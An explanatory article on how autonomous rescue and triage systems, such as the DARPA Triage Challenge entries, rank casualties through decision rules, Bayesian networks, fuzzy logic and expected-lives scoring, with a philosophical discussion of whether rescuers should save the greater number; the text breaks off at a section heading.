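# How autonomous firefighting and triage systems rank lives, and whether their decision rules should be public

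## Which machines now help decide who is rescued first?

Autonomous firefighting and triage systems are robots, drones and computer programs that search burning or collapsed buildings, assess the people inside and recommend whom to treat or evacuate first. When responders cannot reach everyone in time, any such system needs an allocation rule to determine who comes first. Designers write this rule or the system learns it from data. Human responders have long used allocation rules, and designers have mostly started from those.

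Triage means sorting casualties by how soon each needs treatment or evacuation when help is short. Emergency services call an event a mass casualty incident when it produces more casualties than the responders present can treat at once. So a minibus crash with nine injured people is one for two paramedics on a country road, but might not be for a city with twenty ambulances free.

On the first pass, a medic treats almost nobody, but moves from person to person, checks each one quickly and leaves a coloured card. The usual American colours, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, are green for people well enough to get themselves out, yellow for people who need help that can wait, red for people who need it urgently, and black for those who are dead or too badly hurt to help. START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) is a widely used checklist for choosing a colour in under a minute.

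Black, used this way, covers both the dead and casualties who are alive but unlikely to survive with the help available. Some schemes therefore give the second group a separate category, expectant. An ordinary emergency department would treat such a patient first, but in a mass casualty incident the same patient may be treated last, because there are too few staff and several people who could have been saved might die during an hour spent on someone who will probably die anyway.

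Most fire services teach crews to save life first, then contain the incident, then protect property. Under this order, a crew should rescue a tenant before saving the stock in the warehouse next door. But the order doesn't determine which of two tenants a single crew should rescue first.

Fire crews usually have to choose whom to rescue first before they have seen a casualty, so they mostly rank rooms, often without knowing who is in them, rather than patients as a medic doing triage would. Crews entering a smoke-filled house are commonly trained to begin near the fire, where people have the least time, and work back towards the door, unless a neighbour has pointed out a particular bedroom window. Two firefighters can carry one unconscious adult, so whoever they find first tends to leave first, while people further in wait. If the roof is about to fall, the commander may have to weigh the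 crews' lives against the chance that someone inside is alive, and withdrawing the crews ends the search.

*Ethical concerns in rescue robotics* (Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) describes choosing whom to search for first as one of the morally burdensome decisions in disaster work, and notes that responders without a medical role have little guidance on making such decisions. The review also shows how little scholars had written about robots in that position, since only six of the 429 papers found in its search met its criteria.

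### Reporting, recommending and acting

A machine can be involved in these choices at three levels. It can send back only a picture, a temperature or a position on a map, and leave the ranking to a person. It can recommend a category or a rescue order based on sensor data, and a person decides whether to follow it. Or it can act, for instance by dragging one casualty clear before another without anyone approving the order of rescue.

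It is hard to tell from a robot's hardware how much it helps decide who is rescued first. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security brought first responders to El Paso, Texas, to try Cerberus, a four-legged robot built on Boston Dynamics' Spot. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) describes responders steering the robot into a dangerous area from a distance and viewing what its cameras and sensors report. A few weeks later, elsewhere in Texas, three other Spot robots ran software that identified urgent casualties for medics.

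### The DARPA Triage Challenge

Those three belonged to RoboScout, a University of Maryland team competing in the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began the competition in 2023 to find out whether drones, robots and algorithms could help medics in the first minutes of a mass casualty incident. The final ran from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training centre near College Station. Fourteen university and industry teams were due to take part, according to Tucker (2026), who followed RoboScout's preparations.

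Real disasters don't allow controlled comparisons, so DARPA staged simulated ones. About 500 volunteers, chosen from nearly 8,000 applicants, played the wounded. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reports that they wore fake injuries and fake blood, which was warmed beforehand so that it would cool on the ground like real blood. Each volunteer carried a small box with an earpiece that signalled when their character's condition was getting worse.

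DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) describes a competition in which machines were not allowed to touch casualties. Teams first took four component tests: finding casualties; spotting life-threatening bleeding and airway trouble within five minutes; assessing injuries, alertness and evacuation priority; and measuring heart and breathing rates from a distance. The best four teams then did runs alongside human medics. Drones went in first, and the medics followed ten minutes later with phones that showed where each casualty lay and whether the case was urgent.

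The score for these joint runs was a weighted sum:

score = 100 × (0.20 · L/N + 0.25 · F + 0.25 · T + 0.15 · P + 0.15 · E/H)

L is the number of urgent casualties the medics treated in time, and N is the number who would otherwise die before the end of the run. F measures how fast the machines found people, and T measures how fast and correctly they sorted them on the first pass. Both include a penalty for false reports. P is the share of evacuation priorities that were correct. H is the number of seats on the first evacuation vehicles, between 4 and 12, and E is the number of those seats that went to the highest-priority casualties.

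DARPA describes the $1.5 million grand prize as going to the team that saves the most lives, but treating people in time made up a fifth of the score, while speed in finding and first sorting casualties made up half. In the simulation, casualties' conditions stayed fixed for the first ten minutes and began to change only when the medics could enter, so no one got worse while the drones surveyed the scene. By DARPA's definition, a casualty with severe bleeding needs help within five minutes. At a real incident, the survey avoids delaying treatment only if the drones fly while the medics are still on the road, which is how the Maryland team expects its system to work.

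RoboScout won. Together with its medics, it found every casualty the organisers had placed, while two medics working without robots, DARPA's baseline, found about half. The total number of casualties is less clear. TecnoAndroid gives both 54 and 34 for the same scene, a tornado at an outdoor market, while Infobae, an Argentine outlet drawing on a report by the technology site Ars Technica, gives 54. The difference between all and half is large under either count, but it measures only how many casualties were found, not how many would have been saved, and two medics are a thin baseline.

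The runner-up, DART, was a drone-only team led by the research organisation Battelle. It had won both earlier rounds of the challenge, and in the final it took the component prizes for finding casualties, rapid triage and trauma assessment, the test that included evacuation priority. DART's machines therefore ranked people better than RoboScout's when the scene was static. TecnoAndroid attributes RoboScout's overall win to repeated assessment, since its robots kept returning to casualties, whereas DART was very fast but could assess each one only once. Five minutes before the end of the deciding run, the RoboScout team halted treatment to review its priorities and found three people with hidden internal bleeding. The scoring favoured reassessment because DARPA judged evacuation priorities against each casualty's state in the last five minutes. Reassessment also makes medical sense, because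 a patient who looks stable at minute eight may not be at minute twenty.

### How RoboScout arrived at an evacuation priority

RoboScout's drones first photographed open ground in colour and infrared and marked each person they detected on a map. Robot dogs then searched places where the drones had a poor view, such as inside buildings and under vehicles. A dog measured a casualty's pulse with a camera that detected the tiny change in skin colour on the forehead and cheeks with each heartbeat, while a 3D camera tracked the rise and fall of the chest. In a rehearsal that Tucker watched, a dog with a language model (an AI system trained on text and able to hold a conversation) asked a casualty to move her arms, to check whether she could.

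Software then combined the findings. WTOP News' *Can AI turn a robot dog into a first responder?* (2025) quotes the team's leader, aerospace engineer Derek Paley, on an "inference engine" that accumulates evidence, so one assessment may draw on several robots and sensors. In Herschbach (2026), Paley adds that the engine uses historical data as well as live observation, and that it infers things no camera can see, including triage status and evacuation priority. Infobae reports that the historical data are statistics from real trauma cases and that the team calls the system Morty. Medics saw the results as coloured pins: red for high need, yellow for lower need, and black for dead.

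The University of Pennsylvania's entry, described in *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025), similarly uses a drone to find people and ground robots to visit them. A model trained on images and text identifies the injuries, and the colour of each icon on the responder's map shows the severity.

What counted as a correct evacuation priority was DARPA's decision, and the agency published it.

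| Evacuation priority | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Alive, but with no movement and no speech or other sound |
| 2 | Both movement and speech abnormal |
| 3 | Alert, with normal movement and speech, but unable to walk |
| 4 | Able to walk, or dead |

These definitions don't mention age, expected lifespan, rank or nationality. They also have no expectant category, so a casualty with a devastating head injury who is motionless but still breathing gets priority 1, however poor the outlook. A scheme with an expectant category might put that person last.

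The definitions leave gaps that a programmer has to fill. Taken literally, they don't cover someone with a broken neck who talks sensibly but cannot move any limb, because each of the four rows requires movement and speech to be both normal, both abnormal or both absent. The rule also provides no way to choose among casualties with the same priority. If there are six seats and ten priority 1 casualties, any six of them earn the full bonus. Which six the software lists must then depend on something else, even if only the order in which the robots found them.

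### What people still did, and what the machines had not seen

RoboScout's operators had manual control for almost 40% of each run, but only over driving and flying. DARPA required the triage software to work without human help, so team members could not mark a casualty on an image, or confirm or correct a category the system proposed. The 40% figure probably overstates how much they steered, since the clock ran whenever an operator stood within the marked zone around the controls. A team that stayed autonomous for at least 60% of a run earned 15 extra points, so RoboScout seems to have used nearly all the manual time the bonus allowed.

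Here people helped the machines find their way, and the software ranked the casualties alone, which is the reverse of what people often assume. The list then went to a medic, who could ignore it. In the Maryland rehearsal, two medics studied the pins before going in and divided the casualties by number, with one going to casualty 22 and the other to casualty 1.

How far to trust the ranking depends on the data used to train the models. RoboScout's team used more than 4,000 colour images and 1,000 thermal and 3D images, along with synthetic ones. Jeremy Pamplin, the retired army doctor who runs the challenge, says the teams' models still need checking against data from real trauma patients because the teams trained them mostly in simulated conditions, according to UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, a Ukrainian summary of the Ars Technica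 report. Actors in make-up cannot fake abnormal vital signs, so the organisers brought in athletes pedalling exercise bikes to provide fast heart rates and endurance athletes with resting pulses near 40 to provide slow ones. This is a fair test of whether a camera can measure heart rate, but not of whether software can recognise a body going into shock.

Another reason for caution is that the team retrained its models overnight after nothing worked on the first day, as Paley admitted. The models may have adapted to that site, those actors and that brand of fake blood.

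### Robots at real fires

Machines already in fire service are further from deciding who is rescued first. Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous*, published soon after California's 2021 Dixie Fire, describes the Los Angeles City Fire Department's RS3, a 3,500-pound tracked vehicle that drags hose uphill and sprays water at ten times the rate of an ordinary hose. It has worked with crews in buildings with collapsing roofs. An operator up to 900 feet away steers it and watches four camera feeds, one of them thermal, to help find victims. An assistant chief stressed that the operators make the decisions.

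The same article describes a student-built robot that worked on its own. It rolled to a doorway, scanned the walls for heat, aimed its nozzle and put the fire out. It had won a robotics competition but had not yet faced a real fire. It didn't have to choose between people, but a machine that picks which fire to put out first could make that choice indirectly if one fire blocks a nursery and another blocks an office.

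Very probably no fire service yet uses a robot that chooses between trapped people, though the evidence is indirect and there may be an exception somewhere. RS3 has an operator, responders steer the robot that Homeland Security tested in October 2026, and the systems that do rank casualties were still competing for prizes in November. In October 2025, Paley thought RoboScout's technology might be ready for use within a couple of years.

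Machines that move or treat casualties are even further off, and in May 2026 DARPA was only inviting proposals for them. According to Defense News' *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (2026), the agency wanted robots that could work singly or in swarms to drag a soldier ten metres onto a litter, inject drugs, or link up around a limb as a tourniquet. DARPA also mentioned civilian uses in fires and collapsed buildings. Pamplin regards physical rescue as the next step but warns that moving a person without knowing exactly what is wrong can injure or kill them.

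### Rankings that are already in use

Software affects the order of rescue, even though no robot picks one trapped person over another. Its influence comes earlier, through output that looks like plain information.

CLARKE, an AI system that colours each building on a map by how badly a disaster has damaged it, can influence who is rescued first. Users from 63 agencies in 14 US states and Puerto Rico have trained on it, according to Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026). The colours describe only the buildings, but a commander who sends crews to the worst-damaged ones first lets the software set the search order, and someone trapped in a house that looks intact will wait.

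A drone's flight path can have the same effect, even without a damage assessment. Battistuzzi and her co-authors retell a hypothetical case from a 2020 paper by Brandão and colleagues, in which a drone searches for disaster victims from a base in the city centre and returns there to recharge. Many students live in the centre, so the drone mostly finds young people, who are more likely to survive anyway, while older people in outlying districts go unseen for longer. The drone does very well on people found per flight. It would also do well on DARPA's location score, which counts each casualty found and how early, with no extra weight for the worst injured. The position of the charging station produced this preference for the young, which nobody in the example chose.

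Once a robot has found victims, it has to report them to human rescuers in some order. Battistuzzi and colleagues quote Amigoni and Schiaffonati, who argued in 2018 that setting this order already raises a question of fairness. A rescuer with no other information will tend to start with the first victim reported.

Before any of this, control rooms decide which crews to dispatch. They have long used scripted questions to give emergency calls a priority code, and their software proposes which crew to send. When two calls compete for one fire engine, the code helps determine which household waits. Newer tools are meant to do more. Caltech's *mITRAR* (2026) describes a platform, in development with advice from firefighters, that would combine data on a wildfire and quickly generate the best response. Someone will have to define "best", and when a fire threatens two towns, that definition will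 determine how the platform ranks them.

Software comes closest to singling out individuals when it sets evacuation priority, and DARPA wants medics to rely on it. Medics now examine every casualty by hand during primary triage, whereas DARPA's goal is for them to examine the priority casualties (DARPA, 2026). The time saved could save many lives, but a casualty whom the software wrongly marks as non-urgent may see no medic in that first round. Today a medic examining a quiet patient can notice that the triage card is wrong. Under DARPA's plan, correcting the error may depend on a robot returning for a second look.

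## How does a machine turn a scene into an order of rescue?

A system that ranks casualties must estimate each person's condition from incomplete readings and then apply a rule that turns those estimates into an order. Most methods handle one of these jobs better than the other. In START, for example, a medic does the estimating and the method supplies only the rule.

### START as a decision tree

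START is a decision tree: a series of questions in which each answer leads either to a colour or to the next question.

1. Can the casualty walk? If so, green.
2. Is the casualty breathing? If not, open the airway. A casualty who then starts breathing is red, and one who doesn't is black.
3. Is the breathing rate above 30 a minute? If so, red.
4. Does a pressed fingernail take more than two seconds to turn pink again? If so, red. Many services check for a pulse at the wrist instead, because nail colour is hard to see in the dark, and a missing pulse means red.
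5. Can the casualty follow a simple command, such as squeezing a hand? If not, red. If so, yellow.

START tags everyone who is breathing but cannot walk red or yellow, so it has no expectant category. It also checks first whether people can walk, so a man with deep burns who walks to the ambulance is tagged green until someone reassesses him.

The thresholds divide a continuous scale into categories, so a casualty breathing 31 times a minute is red, while an otherwise similar one breathing 30 times is yellow. If a casualty is actually breathing 29 times a minute and a robot's radar makes errors with a standard deviation of three breaths, the radar will read above 30 about 37% of the time and move the casualty from yellow to red.

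Medics also depart from the cutoffs. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* (Carenzo, Gamberini and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,090 simulated casualties from ten years of disaster exercises. Each casualty wore a card showing their vital signs, so the responders didn't have to measure them. They still gave the colour START prescribes in only 83.6% of cases, with 12.6% rated too urgent and 3.7% not urgent enough. A fast heart rate made a too-urgent colour more likely, although START ignores heart rate, and the researchers suspect that clinicians were adding their own judgement. A program applying START to the same cards would give the prescribed colour every time. The study doesn't show whether that would save more lives, because it counted a colour as correct if it agreed with START.

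START also gives the same colours whether two ambulances are coming or twenty. Klein, Burkle and colleagues (2016), in *Qualitative Analysis of Surveyed Emergency Responders*, asked 403 medical responders to rank six factors in triage, including supplies. Of the 47 who had placed a living patient in the expectant category, 62% put supplies among their top four, against 25% of those with no disaster experience. The experienced group wrote that they had used the category because they were short of supplies or transport. Most of the popular decision trees leave supplies out, though one, the Sacco system, includes them. The respondents were volunteers reached through mailing lists and a website, so the percentages are rough, but responders who have made this choice seem to base it partly on the supplies and transport available.

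### Filling in what the robot cannot see

START has no branch for "unknown". A medic can kneel and feel for a pulse, but a robot looking at someone half under a desk may have no breathing rate to use in step 3. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Carnegie Mellon team in the DARPA Triage Challenge handled this with a Bayesian network. The network covers nine findings: severe bleeding, breathing distress, injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs, and the state of the eyes, speech and movement.

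A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows link related findings. Each finding has a table of probabilities that depends only on its "parents", the findings whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete set of findings:

P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × … × P(Xn | parents of Xn)

When the robot has only some of the findings, the software keeps the combinations that match them and adds up the probabilities over every possible value of the missing ones. Statisticians call this marginalising.

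A simplified example uses two findings, a head wound and closed eyes. The team set the chance of closed eyes at 0.7 for someone with a head wound. For illustration, we can assume that the chance is 0.2 for someone without one, and that 30% of casualties have head wounds. For a casualty whose head and eyes are out of view, the chance of closed eyes is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. If the camera then shows closed eyes but not the scalp, the chance of a head wound doubles from 0.30 to (0.3 × 0.7) / 0.35 = 0.60.

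The engineers had no suitable casualty data to learn these numbers from, so they interviewed three emergency-medicine experts and converted their descriptions into probabilities. A strong link, such as between losing a leg and severe bleeding, got a value between 0.8 and 0.95. A moderate link got 0.4 to 0.6, and a weak one stayed close to the baseline rate. The experts then checked the results, and the engineers adjusted the tables by hand.

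The field test took place in the challenge's first round, with 20 casualties, some of them mannequins, over two runs. With nine findings for each casualty, there were 180 possible answers. Without the network, the robots gave 55 answers (31% of the 180) and got 25 right (14% of the 180). With it, they gave 171 (95%) and got 96 right (53%). The nine missing answers were all for one casualty, whom the robots never located.

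Most of the gain came from the system answering more often. The share of its answers that were right rose only from just under half to 56%. The robots' own detectors produced no answer about head injuries for any casualty, yet the network produced 19 and got 15 right. It may have done so largely by defaulting to the most common value, because when a reading is missing, the estimate moves towards what the experts thought typical. That works on average but gives the wrong answer for a casualty whose hidden injury is unusual. On severe bleeding, which strongly affects urgency, the network was right for 12 of 19 casualties, while tossing a coin would average nine or ten.

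The output is a profile of each casualty, with no order among them. Someone still has to decide whether a person with a 0.9 chance of severe bleeding goes before one with a 0.6 chance of severe bleeding and a 0.6 chance of breathing distress.

### Fuzzy rules for where to search

A search robot has to set priorities before it knows where anyone is. In *Hierarchical Integration of Model Predictive and Fuzzy Logic Control* (2022), de Koning and Jamshidnejad divide a simulated disaster site into a grid and calculate a search priority for each cell within a robot's sensor range. The priority depends on the probability that the cell contains a victim, the victim's health on a scale from 0 to 100, and scan certainty, which is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the robots have examined the cell.

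Fuzzy logic lets a value belong partly to two categories. A health score of 35 might count as 0.5 "critical" and 0.5 "medium". Each rule combines three categories. For example, if a victim is highly likely, health is critical and the cell is unknown, then priority is very high. In the usual form of the method, a rule is only as strong as its weakest condition, so conditions met to degrees of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 give it a strength of 0.5. The software then blends the results of all the rules into one number. This removes START's sharp cutoffs, since a slightly different reading usually changes the priority only slightly.

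Three inputs with three categories each need 27 rules. De Koning and Jamshidnejad set theirs "based on intuition" for the simulation, and say that a real system should take them from experts. These are the nine rules for a cell that very probably contains a victim:

| Victim's health | Unscanned cell | Partly scanned cell | Well-scanned cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Very high | Very high | Medium |
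| Medium | Very high | Very high | Medium |
| Stable | High | Medium | High |

In a well-scanned cell, a stable victim outranks a critical one. The rules for a moderately likely victim also rank stable above critical. This contradicts the paper's aim of favouring victims in worse health, and may be a mistake. Anyone can find it because the paper prints all 27 rules, but someone watching the robots would be unlikely to notice it.

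The priorities then feed into a choice of path. The robot adds up the priorities of the cells along each possible path, giving each step 0.6 times the weight of the one before. If ε is that total and ℓ is the number of steps, the path's grade is:

g = 5ε − 2ℓ

Distance therefore counts twice, because a victim three steps further away contributes about a fifth as much to ε (0.6³ ≈ 0.22) and the longer path also loses six points.

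One simulated test shows the effect with two robots and two victims, whose health scores were 20 and 15. Both robots went to the healthier victim, who was nearer, and never found the other, who would die about seven steps sooner under the simulation's formula for declining health. When a central controller coordinated the robots, they found both victims, but the nearer one waited until step 5 instead of step 2. In 20 larger simulations, the coordinated and uncoordinated versions of this system had the fewest deaths of the five methods compared.

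### Ranking by expected lives saved

None of these methods estimates how many people will survive as a result of a choice. Expected-lives ranking does so directly. For a room with n people, it adds up each person's chance of surviving if the robot gets there:

expected survivors = p1 + p2 + … + pn

Suppose a robot can reach only one of two rooms before the ceiling collapses, and anyone it doesn't reach will die. Room 1 holds one person, who has a 0.9 chance of surviving if reached. Room 2 holds two people with a 0.4 chance each. Room 1 scores 0.9 and Room 2 scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the robot goes to Room 1, even though Room 2 holds more people.

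Both scores are averages. Going to Room 1 saves one person 90% of the time. If the chances of the two people in Room 2 are independent, going there saves both 16% of the time, one 48% and nobody 36%.

Small changes in the estimates reverse the order:

| What changes | Room 1 | Room 2 | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.80 | Room 1 |
| Each chance in Room 2 is 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.92 | Room 2 |
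| The chance in Room 1 is 0.86 and each chance in Room 2 is 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.88 | Room 2 |
| The robot is only 85% sure that anyone is in Room 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 | Room 2 |
| Room 2 holds a third person with a 0.4 chance | 0.90 | 1.20 | Room 2 |
| The person in Room 1 has a 0.3 chance even without the robot | 0.60 | 0.80 | Room 2 |

The last row drops the assumption that everyone left behind dies, since a fire crew might already be on the stairs. A rule meant to save the most lives should then count each person's chance of surviving with the robot's help minus their chance without it.

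If the true chances are 0.9 for the person in Room 1 and 0.4 for each of the two people in the other room, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the robot will pick the wrong room more than a quarter of the time. Errors that small would be hard to achieve, given how often the Carnegie Mellon robots were wrong about bleeding. Picking the wrong room lowers the expected number of survivors by only 0.1, because the rooms' totals are 0.9 and 0.8, but the person in Room 1 loses a 0.9 chance of living.

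Ranking by urgency can also reverse the choice. The two people in Room 2 are less likely to survive, so they are probably more badly hurt. START might well colour them red and the person in Room 1 yellow, and a medic following the colours would go to Room 2. A scheme with an expectant category might put the same two people last.

Urgency is a better guide when there is time for a second trip. Suppose the person in Room 1 will still have a 0.9 chance of survival if reached in ten minutes, but the people in Room 2 will be dead in three. Going to Room 2 first and then Room 1 gives 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 expected survivors, while the opposite order gives 0.9. A robot that scored only its next stop would wrongly choose Room 1 first, because 0.9 is higher than 0.8. An expected-lives rule therefore has to compare whole sequences of stops and recalculate everyone's chances for each arrival time.

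Military planners already have software that compares whole plans. Chapman, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Medical Triage Optimization with Logic Programming*, describe 11 scattered casualties, of whom three are "immediate", five "urgent" and three "minor", with five evacuation vehicles between them. Following the categories sends vehicles to the three immediate casualties and two of the urgent ones, however far away they are. But one distant immediate casualty may tie up resources that could have saved several urgent ones. The group's planning tool, GuardianTwin, can instead look for the plan with the highest total of this score, added up over everyone evacuated:

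1 + severity − trip time

Severity ranges from 0 to 1. In experiments with data generated for military exercises, the method reduced casualties by an average of 35.75% compared with standard baselines.

This total differs from the expected number of survivors because every person moved adds a full point, whether or not they live. A worse injury adds more, so for equally short trips the total would favour Room 2. A separate constraint can rule out sending a vehicle that would arrive after the casualty needs life-saving treatment. The unit for trip time determines how many minutes outweigh a worse injury. A single line in the program can also set GuardianTwin to rank soldiers by how soon they can return to duty, which tends to put the lightly wounded first.

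### A rescue rule with no rule for choosing

A machine that keeps recalculating has trouble when its options score almost the same. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot that could protect "people", played by other small robots, from falling into a virtual hole. Every half second, software simulated about 30 possible moves up to ten seconds ahead and scored the danger to everyone involved. If every move left the "person" equally safe, the robot took a move that was safe for itself. Otherwise it took the move least dangerous to the person, even if that meant risking a collision to turn them away from the hole.

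When one person was heading for the hole, the robot saved them every time. The researchers then added a second person at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one person 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In the failed runs, it often set off towards one person, detected the danger to the other, turned round and ran out of time, although it had had enough time to save one.

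The robot was programmed to rescue but had no rule for choosing whom to rescue first. In a blog post with the same title, *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield explains that the team left this rule out deliberately, partly to test a balanced dilemma and partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. Small, chance differences in starting position and timing therefore determined which danger the software detected first, and so who survived.

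Over the 33 runs, the robot saved 22 of its 66 charges. If it had picked one at random in each run, stuck with that choice, and succeeded as reliably as it did with a single charge, it would have saved at least 33. Almost any rule for choosing would therefore have been better than having no rule.

Another remedy is for the robot to change course only when another room scores higher by a set margin, but this favours whoever it detected first. If the margin is 0.15, a robot heading to Room 2, which scores 0.8, would keep going even after finding that Room 1 scores 0.9.

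### Rankings in sensors, routes and thresholds

A robot can rank only the people it has detected, so anything that affects detection also affects the ranking. Search is also the task in which machines have had the most independence. Peña Queralta, Taipalmaa and colleagues judged in *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue* (2020) that robots could by then search fully autonomously, but that rescue still needed human operators.

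Some sensors provide data only on people who were wearing them before they were hurt. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a British system for battlefield triage that combines drone video with heart and breathing rates from a chest strap. If a soldier wearing the strap lies next to a civilian without one, the system has only video of the civilian, and its rule for missing data affects which of them ranks higher. If the software treats missing vital signs as normal, the civilian drops down the list, and if it treats them as alarming, the civilian moves up.

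The labels in the training data can do the same. Ahmad and colleagues had healthy cadets act out six behaviours, and classed arm injury, head injury, limping and collapsing as injured, and running and crawling as uninjured. Soldiers crawl to avoid gunfire, so the crawling label makes sense on a battlefield, but the video model might also label someone crawling with a broken leg as uninjured. The model's 85.7% accuracy measures how well it recognised the acted behaviours, so it wouldn't reveal this problem.

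Detection thresholds based on size make a system more likely to miss smaller people. Suppose an engineer sets a drone's software to ignore warm shapes smaller than 30 pixels, to reduce false alarms from cats and car engines. An adult lying on the ground might fill 40 pixels from that height. A toddler half as tall, with the same proportions, would fill a quarter of the area, or 10 pixels, and would not appear on the map.

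The route matters because people's conditions worsen while they wait. If a robot checks ten rooms along a corridor at one a minute, it reaches the last room nine minutes after the first. If someone in the last room starts with a 0.9 chance of survival that falls by 0.05 a minute, that chance is 0.45 when the robot arrives. The robot would have reached that person first if it had started from the other end of the corridor.

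Memory limits can have a similar effect. To save storage, de Koning and Jamshidnejad's robots keep no record of detected victims who are out of sensor range and have not been chosen as targets. The central computer keeps a record of them, but if it fails, the robots have to find those victims again.

Even a system that assigns robots to rescue particular victims may leave out how badly hurt they are. Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026), in *PA-SaR*, simulate teams of robots that explore a burning building and lead people to the exits. A central program matches robots to tasks by choosing the highest score:

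score = fixed reward × robot's suitability − distance − crowding penalty

The fixed reward is higher for rescuing than for exploring, so robots go to victims before they explore. The crowding penalty keeps robots from searching the same area. The score doesn't account for injury, so if crowding is equal, a robot will go to someone with a sprained ankle nine metres away before someone bleeding heavily ten metres away.

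A time limit may then add a preference by age. If a robot is leading someone out and they make no progress for too long, it stops leading them and the task returns to the queue. The limit is the same for everyone, but in the simulation adults are the most likely to move at each step, followed by elderly people and then children, so children are probably the most likely to exceed it.

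## Should the machine save the greater number?

Ranking rooms by expected survivors assumes that lives can be added together, so that two deaths are worse than one. Most people accept this without argument, but philosophers have found it hard to explain. The simplest test case leaves out medical uncertainty. A robot can save either one person in one room or two people in another, it doesn't have time to do both, and nothing else distinguishes the three people.

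### Taurek's coin toss

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek denied that anyone has a duty to save the larger group just because it is larger. He borrowed a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot in which six people will die without a drug. One, whom Taurek calls David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each.

Taurek argues that if David owned the drug, he could take it all himself without wronging anyone. A third party with no special duties may do for David whatever David may do for himself, so a friend who owned the drug could give it all to him. But if five deaths were so much worse than one that the friend had a duty to prevent them, merely liking David couldn't cancel that duty. Taurek concludes that neither friends nor strangers have such a duty.

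This argument rests on a view about loss. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than his, he can ask "worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would lose five. Taurek says the same of pain, since many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. But if a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, five in one room and one in another, he would save the five, because their value to him adds up. A person's death matters to him because of what that person loses, and that loss is no greater when others die too.

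With no reason to prefer either group, Taurek would toss a coin to give all six people an even chance. He would do the same with fifty people against one.

### Parfit's reply

*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) rejects Taurek's step from what David may do to what a third party may do. Most people think David may favour his own life because it is his, and a bystander who loses nothing either way doesn't share that permission. Parfit tests the step with a choice between one stranger's arm and another stranger's life. The owner of the arm might be allowed to keep it. If that permission extended to everyone, a passer-by who could save either without losing anything would be free to save the arm and let the other person die. Taurek accepted this consequence, but it is a good reason to doubt his premise. A rescue robot has no life of its own at stake and no friends among the casualties, so the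 permissions Taurek starts from don't apply to it.

Parfit also defends adding harms together. Fifty headaches in one person's life can involve more suffering than one migraine, although the person never feels them all at once. Fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much altogether, even though nobody feels the total. He denies that saving the larger group shows less concern for David: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

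The main objection is that a person who puts up with one pain to avoid several others benefits, whereas David gets nothing when he dies so that five strangers can live. Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, traces this unease about combining different people's claims to John Rawls and Thomas Nagel. Adding harms together also seems to imply that enough headaches could outweigh a death. Parfit answers that preventing one very large harm could take priority over preventing any number of much smaller ones, while equal harms still add up. The robot's choice would only require adding equal harms, because all three people stand to lose their lives.

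Refusing to add up different people's losses can lead to circular preferences, as Otsuka shows with three pills and four people who cannot move any limb. One pill would restore both arms to any of the first three people, and further pills would do nothing more for them. The fourth person would regain one limb per pill. If a rescuer compares people in pairs, each pill should go to a different one of the first three, since regaining two limbs is better than regaining one. But the fourth person would regain three limbs if he got all the pills, and each of the others would regain only two, so a direct comparison of those plans favours him. A program that followed these preferences would have no best plan to return. Taurek can avoid the circle by denying that rescuers must prevent the larger of two harms, but then a rescuer would again be allowed to save one person's arm instead of another's life.

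### Breaking a tie

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the larger group without adding claims together. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett, 2009) explains their argument with three people, Alan, Bob and Christine. If a rescuer can save only Alan or Bob, their claims balance. If the rescuer can save Christine along with Bob, Alan's claim still balances Bob's but nothing balances Christine's, so her claim breaks the tie. Scanlon adds that if the rescuer tossed a coin anyway, Christine could complain that the procedure was the same as if she hadn't been there.

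Doggett replies that Christine does make a difference under a coin toss, because a rescuer who saves Bob must then save her too. He has a stronger objection to the idea that any unmatched claim breaks a tie. Suppose a rescuer can save either Fred or George, and saving George would leave enough medicine to save Helga's finger. The rescuer would then have to let Fred die because of Helga's finger. Kamm and Scanlon reject that result, and Kamm argues that taking away Fred's chance for so small a gain fails to respect him. Doggett thinks the rescuer should save George if that would save Helga's legs, and asks what explains the difference between her legs and her finger.

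A programmer would have to answer him, because a robot could easily find two people in equal danger and a third with a crushed hand beside one of them. The problem shows that "break ties in favour of the larger group" is an incomplete instruction, but it doesn't undermine the argument for saving Bob and Christine, since Christine stands to lose as much as Alan does.

### Lotteries weighted by group size

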